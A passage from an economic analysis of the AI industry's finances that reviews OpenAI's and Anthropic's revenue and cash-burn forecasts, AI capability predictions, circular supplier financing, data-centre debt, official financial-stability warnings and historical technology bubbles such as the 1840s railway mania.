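Revenue matched or beat twelve of these fourteen forecasts and appears to have fallen just short of the other two. The forecasts cover only six yearly results, so they are not fourteen separate tests.

OpenAI's first revenue forecast was its least accurate. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) reported that the company expected $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By August 2023 it was already earning about $80 million a month, according to Fortune (2023). Later forecasts were much closer. In autumn 2024 OpenAI expected $11.6 billion for 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years*, and by the following spring it had raised the figure to $12.7 billion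 (Quartz, 2025). Its forecasts for individual products could still be wrong. During 2025 OpenAI cut its five-year forecast for AI agents by $26 billion, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* (2025), while its total for that year rose slightly.

Anthropic underestimated its revenue by more. In early 2025, it forecast $12 billion for 2027 in its base case and $34.5 billion in its best case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. It earned nearly the best-case amount in the first nine months of 2026. Even its January 2026 forecast of up to $18 billion for that year (Dey, 2026, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*) had proved too low by July or August. TipRanks (2025) wrote that Anthropic expected nearly $7 billion for 2025, which would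 be a clear miss, but this figure was probably the annualized rate at the time.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic beat its forecasts for both revenue and operating profit. It had told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit. Revenue was $11.6 billion and operating profit was $974 million, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). This was an easier test than a yearly forecast, because two-thirds of the quarter was over when The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reported the expected figures around the start of June.

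Amodei made a riskier prediction in December 2025, when he said that Anthropic's revenue would probably pass OpenAI's within a year (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion. Part of that lead comes from accounting, since Anthropic counts the cloud companies' fees as revenue. FutureSearch estimated that excluding those fees could cut Anthropic's figure by 20–40%, but even a 40% cut would leave Anthropic slightly ahead.

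OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini notes that OpenAI won't explain how it calculates the rate. This is a different kind of miss from those in the table, because companies often set internal targets higher than the forecasts they give investors. But it is the first sign in years that OpenAI's sales may be lower than it planned.

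### OpenAI's costs grew faster than its forecasts

The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives three successive forecasts of OpenAI's annual cash flow, and later reports extend the series. Figures are in billions of dollars, and negative numbers mean that OpenAI spends more cash than it takes in.

| Forecast made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
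| Early 2025 | −7 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +14 |
| Autumn 2025 | −9 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −69 |
| Early 2026 | −8 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −179 |
| May 2026 | | | | | −305 |
| July 2026 | | | | | −278 |
| December 2026 | | −45 | −40 | | |

The May and July totals come from 鲍 (2026), *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, and may not be based on exactly the same definition of cash, but the direction is clear. In about eighteen months, OpenAI's plan went from producing a small surplus by 2030 to needing $278 billion in outside funding.

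OpenAI's forecasts from early 2025 show why a revenue forecast alone is a poor guide to profit. OpenAI will probably bring in about $6 billion more revenue in 2026 than it expected then, but use up about $37 billion more cash. According to The Decoder, the cost of running its models for users quadrupled in 2025, partly because demand exceeded its plans and it had to buy expensive computing at short notice. Its gross margin that year was 33%, against a target of 46%. OpenAI also chose to spend more on future models, and some of that spending may pay off later.

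OpenAI's expected date of first profit has slipped by only a year, but its losses are much larger than it forecast. In 2024 it expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, not counting pay in shares, and to make a profit in 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. Its adjusted operating losses, which also leave out pay in shares, came to $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. In April 2025 it still expected to generate cash from 2029, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029* (2025). By early 2026 it had moved that date to 2030. Investors have to fund the larger losses in the meantime.

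Anthropic has predicted profit both too early and too late. *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* (Muppidi) reports that in January 2026 the company raised its revenue forecast but delayed the date when it expected to generate cash. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year, its operations generated cash for the first time. But the company made an operating loss again in the third quarter, and it warns in its filing that losses will continue.

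The forecasts that matter most to today's investors are not yet due:

| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue of up to $55 billion | January 2026 | 2027 |
| OpenAI: revenue of about $105 billion | By December 2026 | 2027 |
| Anthropic: break-even | 2025 | 2028 |
| OpenAI: operating loss of about $74 billion | Summer 2025 | 2028 |
| Anthropic: revenue of $190–200 billion | By August 2026 | 2028 |
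| OpenAI: revenue of $125 billion | Early 2025 | 2029 |
| OpenAI: a profit, on revenue of about $200 billion | 2025 | 2030 |
| OpenAI: revenue of $350 billion | July 2026 | 2030 |

OpenAI's forecasts of heavy losses through 2028 and profit in 2030 come from documents that Smith (2025) describes in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. Reuters reported Anthropic's 2028 revenue target of $190-200 billion in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic's most optimistic forecast for 2028 was $70 billion, according to *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* (Muppidi). Some of the distant figures depend on businesses that barely exist. OpenAI's forecasts for 2030, for example, include $102 billion from advertising, which ChatGPT only began to test in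 February 2026. The Information, which first published many of these leaked figures, doubts that anyone should take OpenAI's 2030 forecasts seriously.

### Stargate and other building plans

In January 2025 Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle went to the White House to announce Stargate, a venture that would spend $500 billion on American data centres for OpenAI within four years. They said they would put the first $100 billion to work immediately. Six months later the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not yet completed any data-centre deals. OpenAI meanwhile made large agreements of its own with Oracle and others, used the Stargate name for those too, and said in September 2025 that the programme was ahead of schedule. Its first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running by then, but in March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to enlarge it.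 The first $100 billion was plainly not put to work immediately. The full $500 billion isn't due until January 2029, and the signed agreements don't guarantee that the data centres will be built.

OpenAI cut its wider plan for compute spending by about a third in February 2026 and restored nearly all of the cut in July, if the original plan is spread evenly over time. *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion* (Mathew, 2026) reports that a target of about $600 billion replaced Altman's $1.4 trillion. The new target covers the five years to 2030, while Smith describes the $1.4 trillion as commitments over eight years, so five years' worth would be $875 billion. In July the target rose to $856 billion.

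### Predictions about what AI could do

The following predictions about AI capabilities are well-known examples that had a date attached. They can't show how often AI leaders' predictions come true, because the leaders give hundreds of interviews and journalists repeat the boldest lines, so no rule can produce a fair sample of their remarks.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
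| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small paid service in June 2025 |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Not in 2025. In January 2026 he gave the date as 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce | Agents arrived, but most firms reported no effect |
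| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs from his company Isomorphic in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | A year later the company moved the date to the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, and nearly all of it in twelve | Late for the industry, but close to true inside leading labs |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find new insights in 2026 | They did, most clearly in mathematics |
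| Altman, October 2025 | An AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 | Probably met, though nobody agreed on a test |

The accuracy of Amodei's prediction about AI-written code depends on whose code is counted. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code for many teams at Anthropic, but Alphabet, one of the world's largest software companies, put its own share at about half in February 2026. The forecast was wrong about programmers as a whole on its original dates. Dismissing it as empty hype would have been a larger mistake, however, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

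The best independent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. This supports Altman's forecast of a research assistant. It doesn't settle Musk's forecast, because a model can be better than most programmers at programming without being smarter than everyone at everything.

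Predictions about code and mathematics have been more accurate than those about cars and medicines. A computer can check a program or a proof within minutes, so a lab can train a model on millions of attempts. A drug has to go through trials in people, and a car has to handle rare dangers on real streets. Hassabis has been more cautious than the others about general intelligence, and in 2025 he predicted it was five to ten years away. That forecast can't be proved wrong before 2035, so it can't be counted as a success yet.

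### Have ordinary companies become more productive?

Altman's remark about agents was partly a claim about economics, and economists have since asked companies about AI's effects. *Firm Data on AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives from representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI. More than 80% said it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

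This is much better evidence than a handful of success stories, but executives may not notice a small gain. A firm whose sales vary by 5% from year to year can't easily tell whether AI added 0.5%. Most of the three years also came before AI agents could do long tasks, and the executives who answered used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output 0.8% higher and employment 0.7% lower. A 1.4% productivity gain is respectable for one technology. Across the US economy it would be worth roughly $420 billion a year, but even if firms paid all of it to AI companies, it would cover only about an eighth of the $3.55 trillion a year required in Van Nieuwerburgh's model. Consumers and foreign customers would pay for some of the rest, and productivity could keep rising after three years. But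 if the executives are right, the largest revenue forecasts are wrong or at least premature.

Newer evidence suggests that the executives may have been too cautious. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the work with some of the same people, it estimated in February 2026 that AI now cut the time by about 18%. The plausible range ran from 38% less time to 9% more, and many programmers refused to do tasks without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The first result also shows that surveys can mislead, because people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them.

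Spending has grown faster than measured productivity. According to FutureSearch, more than 11,900 customers now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Companies rarely increase spending that quickly on something they find useless, but they may still be experimenting, or buying AI because their competitors do. Demand is also concentrated, with five customers supplying about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. We can't tell from these figures whether the buyers' own profits have risen.

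### How far to trust a good record

OpenAI's and Anthropic's record is a reason to take their revenue forecasts for the next year seriously. It is a much weaker reason to believe their forecasts for 2030, because no AI lab has yet reached the end of a five-year forecast, and the companies have changed their few early figures for distant years almost every time they met investors. A company that will soon need more money also has an incentive to set next year's target low enough to beat, but it faces no immediate consequences for setting a distant target too high.

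The sample is biased too, because journalists seek out the forecasts of companies that succeeded. Builder.ai, a London start-up backed by Microsoft, told lenders to expect $220 million in revenue for 2024. Its actual revenue was about a quarter of that, and the company collapsed in 2025. It would not appear in a table of leading labs. Luck can also produce an impressive record. If 64 start-ups each had an even chance of beating their forecast every year, about eight would beat it three years in a row, and investors would hear most about those eight.

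Fast growth also reveals little about where it will stop. Suppose a company starts with $1 billion of revenue, almost triples it at first, and then slows down as it fills a market worth K billion dollars a year. On the standard S-shaped curve, its revenue after t years, in billions, is

K / (1 + (K − 1) × 3^−t)

After two years, the company has $8.3 billion if its market is $100 billion and $8.9 billion if its market is $1 trillion. An investor could hardly tell the two cases apart, though the company will end up ten times as large in one as in the other. After five years the gap is obvious, at $71 billion against $196 billion, but the investor will have bought the shares long before then.

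OpenAI's revenue grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 3.5-fold in 2025, and will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026. It has told investors that revenue will triple in 2027, to $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). To get there from November's rate of about $50 billion a year, revenue would have to grow nearly 10% every month until the end of 2027. The recent pause in growth may reflect only one badly received model, and OpenAI has recovered from slow periods before. But growth now has to speed up to meet the forecast, whereas in the years when OpenAI beat its revenue forecasts, it could do so even as growth slowed.

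## Who is paying for the build-out, and is the demand circular?

The data centres need funding years before anyone can tell whether the 2030 forecasts were right. Until 2025 most of the money came from the profits of a few very rich companies. In 2026 those companies and their partners borrowed heavily. Some suppliers also invested in their customers or guaranteed those customers' bills, an arrangement known as circular financing. Critics suspect this makes the demand for AI look larger than it is.

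### From profits to borrowing

If a company builds a data centre out of its profits and nobody rents it, only the company's shareholders lose. Tech shareholders were already restless in February 2026, when the analyst Luria summed up their complaint to the tech giants for Fortune (2026) as "you're investing all our money". By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, so they had to fund further growth from savings or with outside money.

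Much of the money for the build-out is borrowed. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve found borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The total outstanding in public markets is more than $1.1 trillion. That figure excludes private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders, for which nobody has a good count.

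Most of the new debt is probably quite safe. Technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of it, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Fed report. Microsoft or Alphabet could repay a bond from profits that have little to do with AI. The debt of developers and smaller cloud companies is riskier because their main asset is often a contract with someone else.

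### How Meta keeps a data centre off its balance sheet

Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana shows how a strong company can support a large debt without reporting it as its own. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a separate company, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of it. The separate company borrowed about $27 billion to build the data centre, which Meta agreed to rent.

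*AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* (董), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the terms of Meta's lease. The first lease runs for four years from 2029, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years. If Meta leaves early, it has to compensate the bondholders for any shortfall in the buildings' value, an obligation accountants call a residual value guarantee. For example, if Meta had guaranteed a value of $20 billion and the buildings turned out to be worth $12 billion, it would owe $8 billion.

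A lease does not count as a liability until it starts, and Meta has recorded nothing for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. Both promises appear in the notes to its accounts, but an investor who looks only at Meta's reported debt will miss them. The bondholders get much of the protection of a 20-year lease, although Meta has signed for only four years.

Chip makers do something similar when they guarantee the future value of chips that smaller companies use as collateral for loans, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes. The guarantee makes lenders more willing to finance the chips.

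### What the $3 trillion contains

Two recent counts of the industry's future commitments both came to just over $3 trillion, though they cover different companies. Bloomberg counted Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, gives the breakdown as $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders. The Fed left out existing debt and added NVIDIA and Broadcom, another chip designer, but published only rough totals. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's figure from the seven companies' filings:

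| Commitment, around June 2026 | Total | Largest single amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707.0 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion |

Most of this is ordinary business planned a long way ahead. The companies will get buildings, chips and electricity in return, and some of the orders will become part of next year's capital expenditure, so adding the $3 trillion to spending forecasts would count some money twice. The total also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and the films and programmes that Amazon licenses. Some orders are included along with the orders for their parts, as when Microsoft orders chips from NVIDIA and NVIDIA orders the components.

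The figures are also undiscounted. A $100 billion lease paid in equal instalments over 20 years has a present value of about $57 billion at a 6% discount rate, but the total includes the full $100 billion. The Fed therefore warns against comparing the total with the seven companies' reported debt of about $800 billion.

The speed of the increase is harder to dismiss. Alphabet's commitments passed $1 trillion in October, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reports that the rating agency's count for five companies rose from $350 billion in 2023 to about $2.8 trillion. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports a much lower July count of $1.65 trillion by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. A gap that large suggests that investors have no agreed way to measure these commitments.

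### A circular sale, step by step

Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in a cloud start-up, and the start-up spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. Making the chips costs $2.5 billion, roughly the proportion at NVIDIA. Ignoring tax, the chip maker reports:

- revenue of $10 billion
- production costs of $2.5 billion
- a profit of $7.5 billion
- an investment worth $10 billion

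The start-up reports $10 billion of chips, no debt and no sales so far. If the chips last five years, it will record $2 billion of depreciation a year.

Neither company has broken any accounting rule. But together they have paid $2.5 billion to outside factories and received nothing from anyone else. The chip maker reported a profit of $7.5 billion in a year when its cash fell by $2.5 billion, and that profit is a claim on whatever the start-up will earn.

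The outcome now depends on the customers who rent the chips. Suppose the start-up has 60% of its revenue left after running costs, the chip maker's shares entitle it to all of that cash, and investors require a 10% annual return.

| Outside customers pay, per year for five years | What the investment is really worth | Chip maker's profit after correcting for this |
|---|---|---|
| $4.4 billion | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
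| $2.2 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Nothing | Nothing | −$2.5 billion |

The sale in the top row reflected real final demand, so it hardly matters that the chip maker paid for it in advance, but there was never any such demand in the bottom row. The accounts look identical in the first year, so circular sales are hard to judge from outside. They can also inflate share prices. If investors expect the $7.5 billion to recur every year and value the chip maker at 30 times its profit, the sale supports $225 billion of market value.

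So the charge of circularity depends largely on how much of a lab's computing its customers pay for. Anthropic's customers now cover its compute bill, while OpenAI still relies on investors, some of whom are its suppliers, for more than half of its spending. The charge is therefore much stronger against OpenAI, but it still has some force against Anthropic, because a lab's customers may include start-ups that pay their bills with venture capital.

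### The deals as they now stand

In February 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. This replaced a plan to invest $100 billion, which the two companies had announced in September 2025 as a nonbinding letter of intent. Many diagrams of the AI money loop still show the $100 billion investment. Several other deals have also changed since they were announced, mostly by getting bigger.

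| Supplier and customer | What the supplier puts in | What the customer has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and OpenAI | $30 billion for shares, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion | Chips, largely through cloud companies |
| AMD and OpenAI | The right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Chips that draw six gigawatts |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion | About $250 billion of computing |
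| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, $35 billion of it conditional | About $138 billion of computing |
| Oracle and OpenAI | No investment, but Oracle borrows to build | About $300 billion of computing |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion by 2024, and up to $25 billion more pledged in April 2026 | At least $110 billion of computing |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $40 billion pledged in April 2026, on top of an earlier stake | At least $121.3 billion of computing |
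| Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion | At least $44.9 billion of computing from Microsoft |

Money from suppliers explains only a modest part of the biggest companies' revenue from the AI boom. Amazon and Google have pledged Anthropic roughly a third of what it must pay them. Even if Anthropic spent all of that money with them, it would need to get the other two-thirds from customers or other investors. NVIDIA's $30 billion is also small compared with its sales, which now run at about $460 billion a year.

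AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, is in effect giving OpenAI a discount on chips, paid in AMD shares. OpenAI earns the shares in batches as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price passes certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to help pay for the chips. AMD has to subtract the value of the rights to these shares from its revenue, so its accounts show part of the cost, but they use the value on the day of the deal, which may be far below what the shares are worth later.

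NVIDIA's guarantee deserves more attention than its shares in OpenAI. OpenAI will rent a campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. NVIDIA must pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its payments. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion, the cap shrinks over 20 years, and NVIDIA may never pay any of it. But OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when NVIDIA's own sales would be falling. NVIDIA signed in August, after the date of the filings behind the $3 trillion, so that total excludes this guarantee. Adding it would nearly double the guarantees in the total.

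The smaller cloud companies are more closely tied to their suppliers. NVIDIA owns part of CoreWeave, sells it chips and agreed in 2025 to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot rent to other customers. In *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*, Tangermann (2026) fears that such links would spread one company's failure to others. According to The Decoder, the larger companies would also find it hard to cut spending, because investors have priced in future AI profits. A company that cut back would appear to have lost faith in AI, and its shares would fall.

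### What happened to Lucent

People who worry about circular demand usually point to the makers of telephone and internet equipment, which lent to their own customers around 2000. Lucent, the largest in America, had promised its customers some $8 billion in loans and guarantees by the end of 2000, about a quarter of its annual sales. Many of the borrowers were new telecom companies that could not get enough credit elsewhere. When investors stopped funding them, Lucent lost future orders and money it had already lent.

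One of these customers was Winstar, which sold wireless connections to offices. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, and Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A judge later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to take equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report more revenue at the end of a quarter. An appeals court upheld an order that Lucent return about $188 million.

NVIDIA's $105 billion guarantee is also about a quarter of its annual sales. But there are two big differences. NVIDIA's profit in a single quarter is more than half the guarantee, while Lucent was short of cash by the time its customers failed. And OpenAI takes in $10 billion a quarter, while Winstar had little revenue. The second difference would matter less if OpenAI's sales kept stagnating while its bills rose.

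The Fed compared the AI build-out with the telecom boom and concluded that AI investment may soon outpace it. The build-out had differed from the telecom boom because hyperscalers could pay from their own cash, but according to EconoTimes, the Fed thinks this held down their borrowing only until this year.

### When it makes sense to fund a customer

Demand can be real even when the supplier finances it. Car makers lend money to people who buy their cars, and the buyers repay the loans from wages earned outside the car industry. A supplier may also know more about a customer than a bank does. NVIDIA can see which labs use its chips well and what they plan to order next, so it may be right to take a risk that a bank would refuse.

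The strongest evidence for this defence is that compute was scarce in 2026, which kept rents high even for old chips. If a supplier's sales depended on funding its own customers, we would expect idle machines and falling rents, as happened in Lucent's industry when most of its new fibre lay unused.

The shortage of computing proves that people wanted it at this year's prices, but labs subsidise some of those prices. OpenAI's users would probably ask fewer questions if they had to cover all of its costs. The shortage may also end long before the loans funding the build-out are due.

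### What changes when the money is borrowed

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and its value falls by 30%. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose $3 billion. If they put in $2 billion and borrowed the rest, they lose all $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. The total loss is the same, but borrowing can pass part of it to an insurer or a fund that never meant to bet on AI.

Debt also has a due date. An owner without debt can wait for rents to recover, but one with a payment due next month may have to rent out its chips at almost any price. That pushes down rents for everyone else and makes the next default more likely. This is how the credit cycle that Kindleberger and Minsky described turns from a rush into a panic.

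Among the large companies, this matters most for Oracle. According to The Next Web (2026), its capital expenditure reached 174% of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, up from 47% four years earlier. Its credit rating was one notch above junk in July, and it planned to raise $45–50 billion. Much of what it builds is for OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would lose the customer and still owe the debt. Oracle told investors in October that it expects positive free cash flow again in 2028. In the meantime, it will depend more on its suppliers and customers, because it plans to have suppliers finance some of its equipment and customers pay in advance.

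Investors can insure Oracle's debt with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In December 2025 the price reached about 1.5% a year, the highest since 2009, so insuring $10 million of debt cost $150,000 annually. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the insurer stands to lose 60%, and the price implies a yearly chance of default of

1.5% / 0.6 = 2.5%

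That comes to about 12% over five years. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for bearing risk and some traders bought Oracle's swaps to protect against a general fall in AI shares. Still, the price had been only about 0.4% in mid-2025.

Private credit funds, which hold some of the riskiest loans, had troubles in 2026. 樊 reports that prices of business development companies, a type of listed or semi-public loan fund, had fallen, that funds were still limiting withdrawals, and that more money was leaving than arriving. Withdrawal limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but they also frighten potential investors. Many of these funds lent heavily to software companies, so they could lose money on those loans if AI takes away the companies' business, and on data centres if AI disappoints.

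### What the official warnings say

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), thought an AI bust was possible but unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not paying for the boom with debt. His reasoning was good, but within a year companies were using debt to pay for it. By January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, along with tighter credit, could reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points.

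The Bank of England raised concerns about loans earlier, in December 2025, citing industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years and that about half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the largest economies, had warned that October that high asset prices made markets vulnerable to a disorderly fall, though it did not single out AI.

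The Fed's report of November 2026 is the most detailed of these warnings. It was the first to include a section on data-centre borrowing. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said afterwards that complicated financing can worsen a market fall because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The Fed has also begun to model how the economy would fare if AI disappointed. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, also brought up changes in AI funding.

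Newspapers gave the most space to a survey in which 87% of the Fed's market contacts (20 of 23) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% (10 of 20) in the spring. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks and weak AI earnings among their concerns, so the figure does not measure worry about debt alone. None of these institutions has predicted a crash, and the Fed still considers American banks sound.

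### Who would lose, and would governments step in?

Shareholders in the labs and developers would lose first. Holders of the riskier debt would lose next, according to Lichtenberg, including high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit vehicles. People with pensions or insurance policies may own some of this debt without knowing it. Where a financially strong company has given a guarantee, its shareholders would bear part of the loss, so NVIDIA's shareholders could end up covering OpenAI's rent.

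The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private credit funds and the utilities that supply them, including loans to some of the safest borrowers in the world. If the banks lost 5% of that, they would lose about $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan alone earned in 2025, and they could absorb it. A crisis like 2008 would require much larger losses, or a panic in which lenders stopped trusting each other because they could not tell who held the bad loans.

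The argument about a public rescue began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the remark within a day. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading lab failed, others would take its place.

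Sacks's point works well if a single lab fails but less well if several fail together, which is more likely when they share suppliers, lenders and landlords. Even then the government would not have to save the companies to save the technology. A bankruptcy court can hand a data centre to its lenders, and the new owners would want to keep it running.

A promise not to rescue anyone is also hard to believe, because officials who mean it today might change their minds if insurers were failing or if they feared that China would overtake American AI. Lenders who expect a rescue will charge too little for the risk, which encourages more borrowing. The US government has already shown that it will put money into a technology company it considers strategic: it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

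Public money can also help fund the build-out even if no company needs rescuing. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. If the full cost of a typical $8.2 billion campus qualified, taxpayers would cover about $2.9 billion of it.

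## What happened in earlier technology booms?

Studies that chose many booms by a fixed rule are a safer starting point than Lucent's alarming story, because people can find a past boom to support almost any view of the present one.

### How often do booms end in a crash?

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. For 37 of them (73%), the shares of the company behind the innovation went through a bubble. Sorescu and colleagues define a bubble as a rapid rise in price followed by a decline. This is looser than defining it as a price above fundamental value, because it includes shares that rose on reasonable hopes and fell when those hopes weren't met. The bubbles were bigger when the innovation was more radical, was more visible to the public, and gained more of its usefulness from products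 other companies built around it, and AI would score highly on all three.

Shareholders who held from the start of the bubble to the end still did unusually well on average. If a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls to $150, someone who bought at the start gains 50%, while someone who bought at the peak loses half. But these innovations all turned out to be important, which nobody could have known when buying the shares.

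*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) identified booms using only information available to investors at the time. It searched American data from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from earlier losses. Of the 40 booms it found, 21 crashed, meaning that prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom.

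| Gain over two years, both in total and beyond the market's | Cases | Crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | | 14% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% |

Fama was still right about average returns. Over the next two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average for all 40 was about zero, the same as the market's. Someone who correctly foresaw a crash could lose a lot of money by betting on it too early. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999 and rose another 113% over the next 17 months. By March 2001, they had fallen to 32% below their March 1999 level.

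A few signs helped predict which booms would end badly: accelerating prices, rising volatility, more companies issuing new shares, and the youngest companies rising most. Sales growth helped somewhat abroad but not in the American data. The American result weakens the argument that fast sales growth justifies AI share prices. The 40 cases are not all independent, since four belong to the boom of the late 1920s and four to that of the late 1990s. But Greenwood and colleagues also found 107 such rises in foreign markets, and about half of those crashed too.

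### British railways in the 1840s

Railways already worked and made money in 1843, when a run of good harvests revived interest in building more. By the November 1845 deadline for applying to Parliament, promoters had proposed an estimated 1,263 new lines. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that construction reached 6.7% of British GDP in 1847. The figure for AI in America today is roughly 2.5%.

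Rail passenger numbers rose by 180% during the 1840s, but the length of the network rose by 205%, much of the new track ran through thinly populated country, and rival lines cut their fares. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) compares promoters' promises with the results. Promoters told investors that a mile of new line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. It usually cost 50–100% more and seems to have brought in £1,000–1,500. Investors had expected yearly revenue of 10% of the cost but got between 2.5% and 5%, and coal and staff still had to be paid for out of that.

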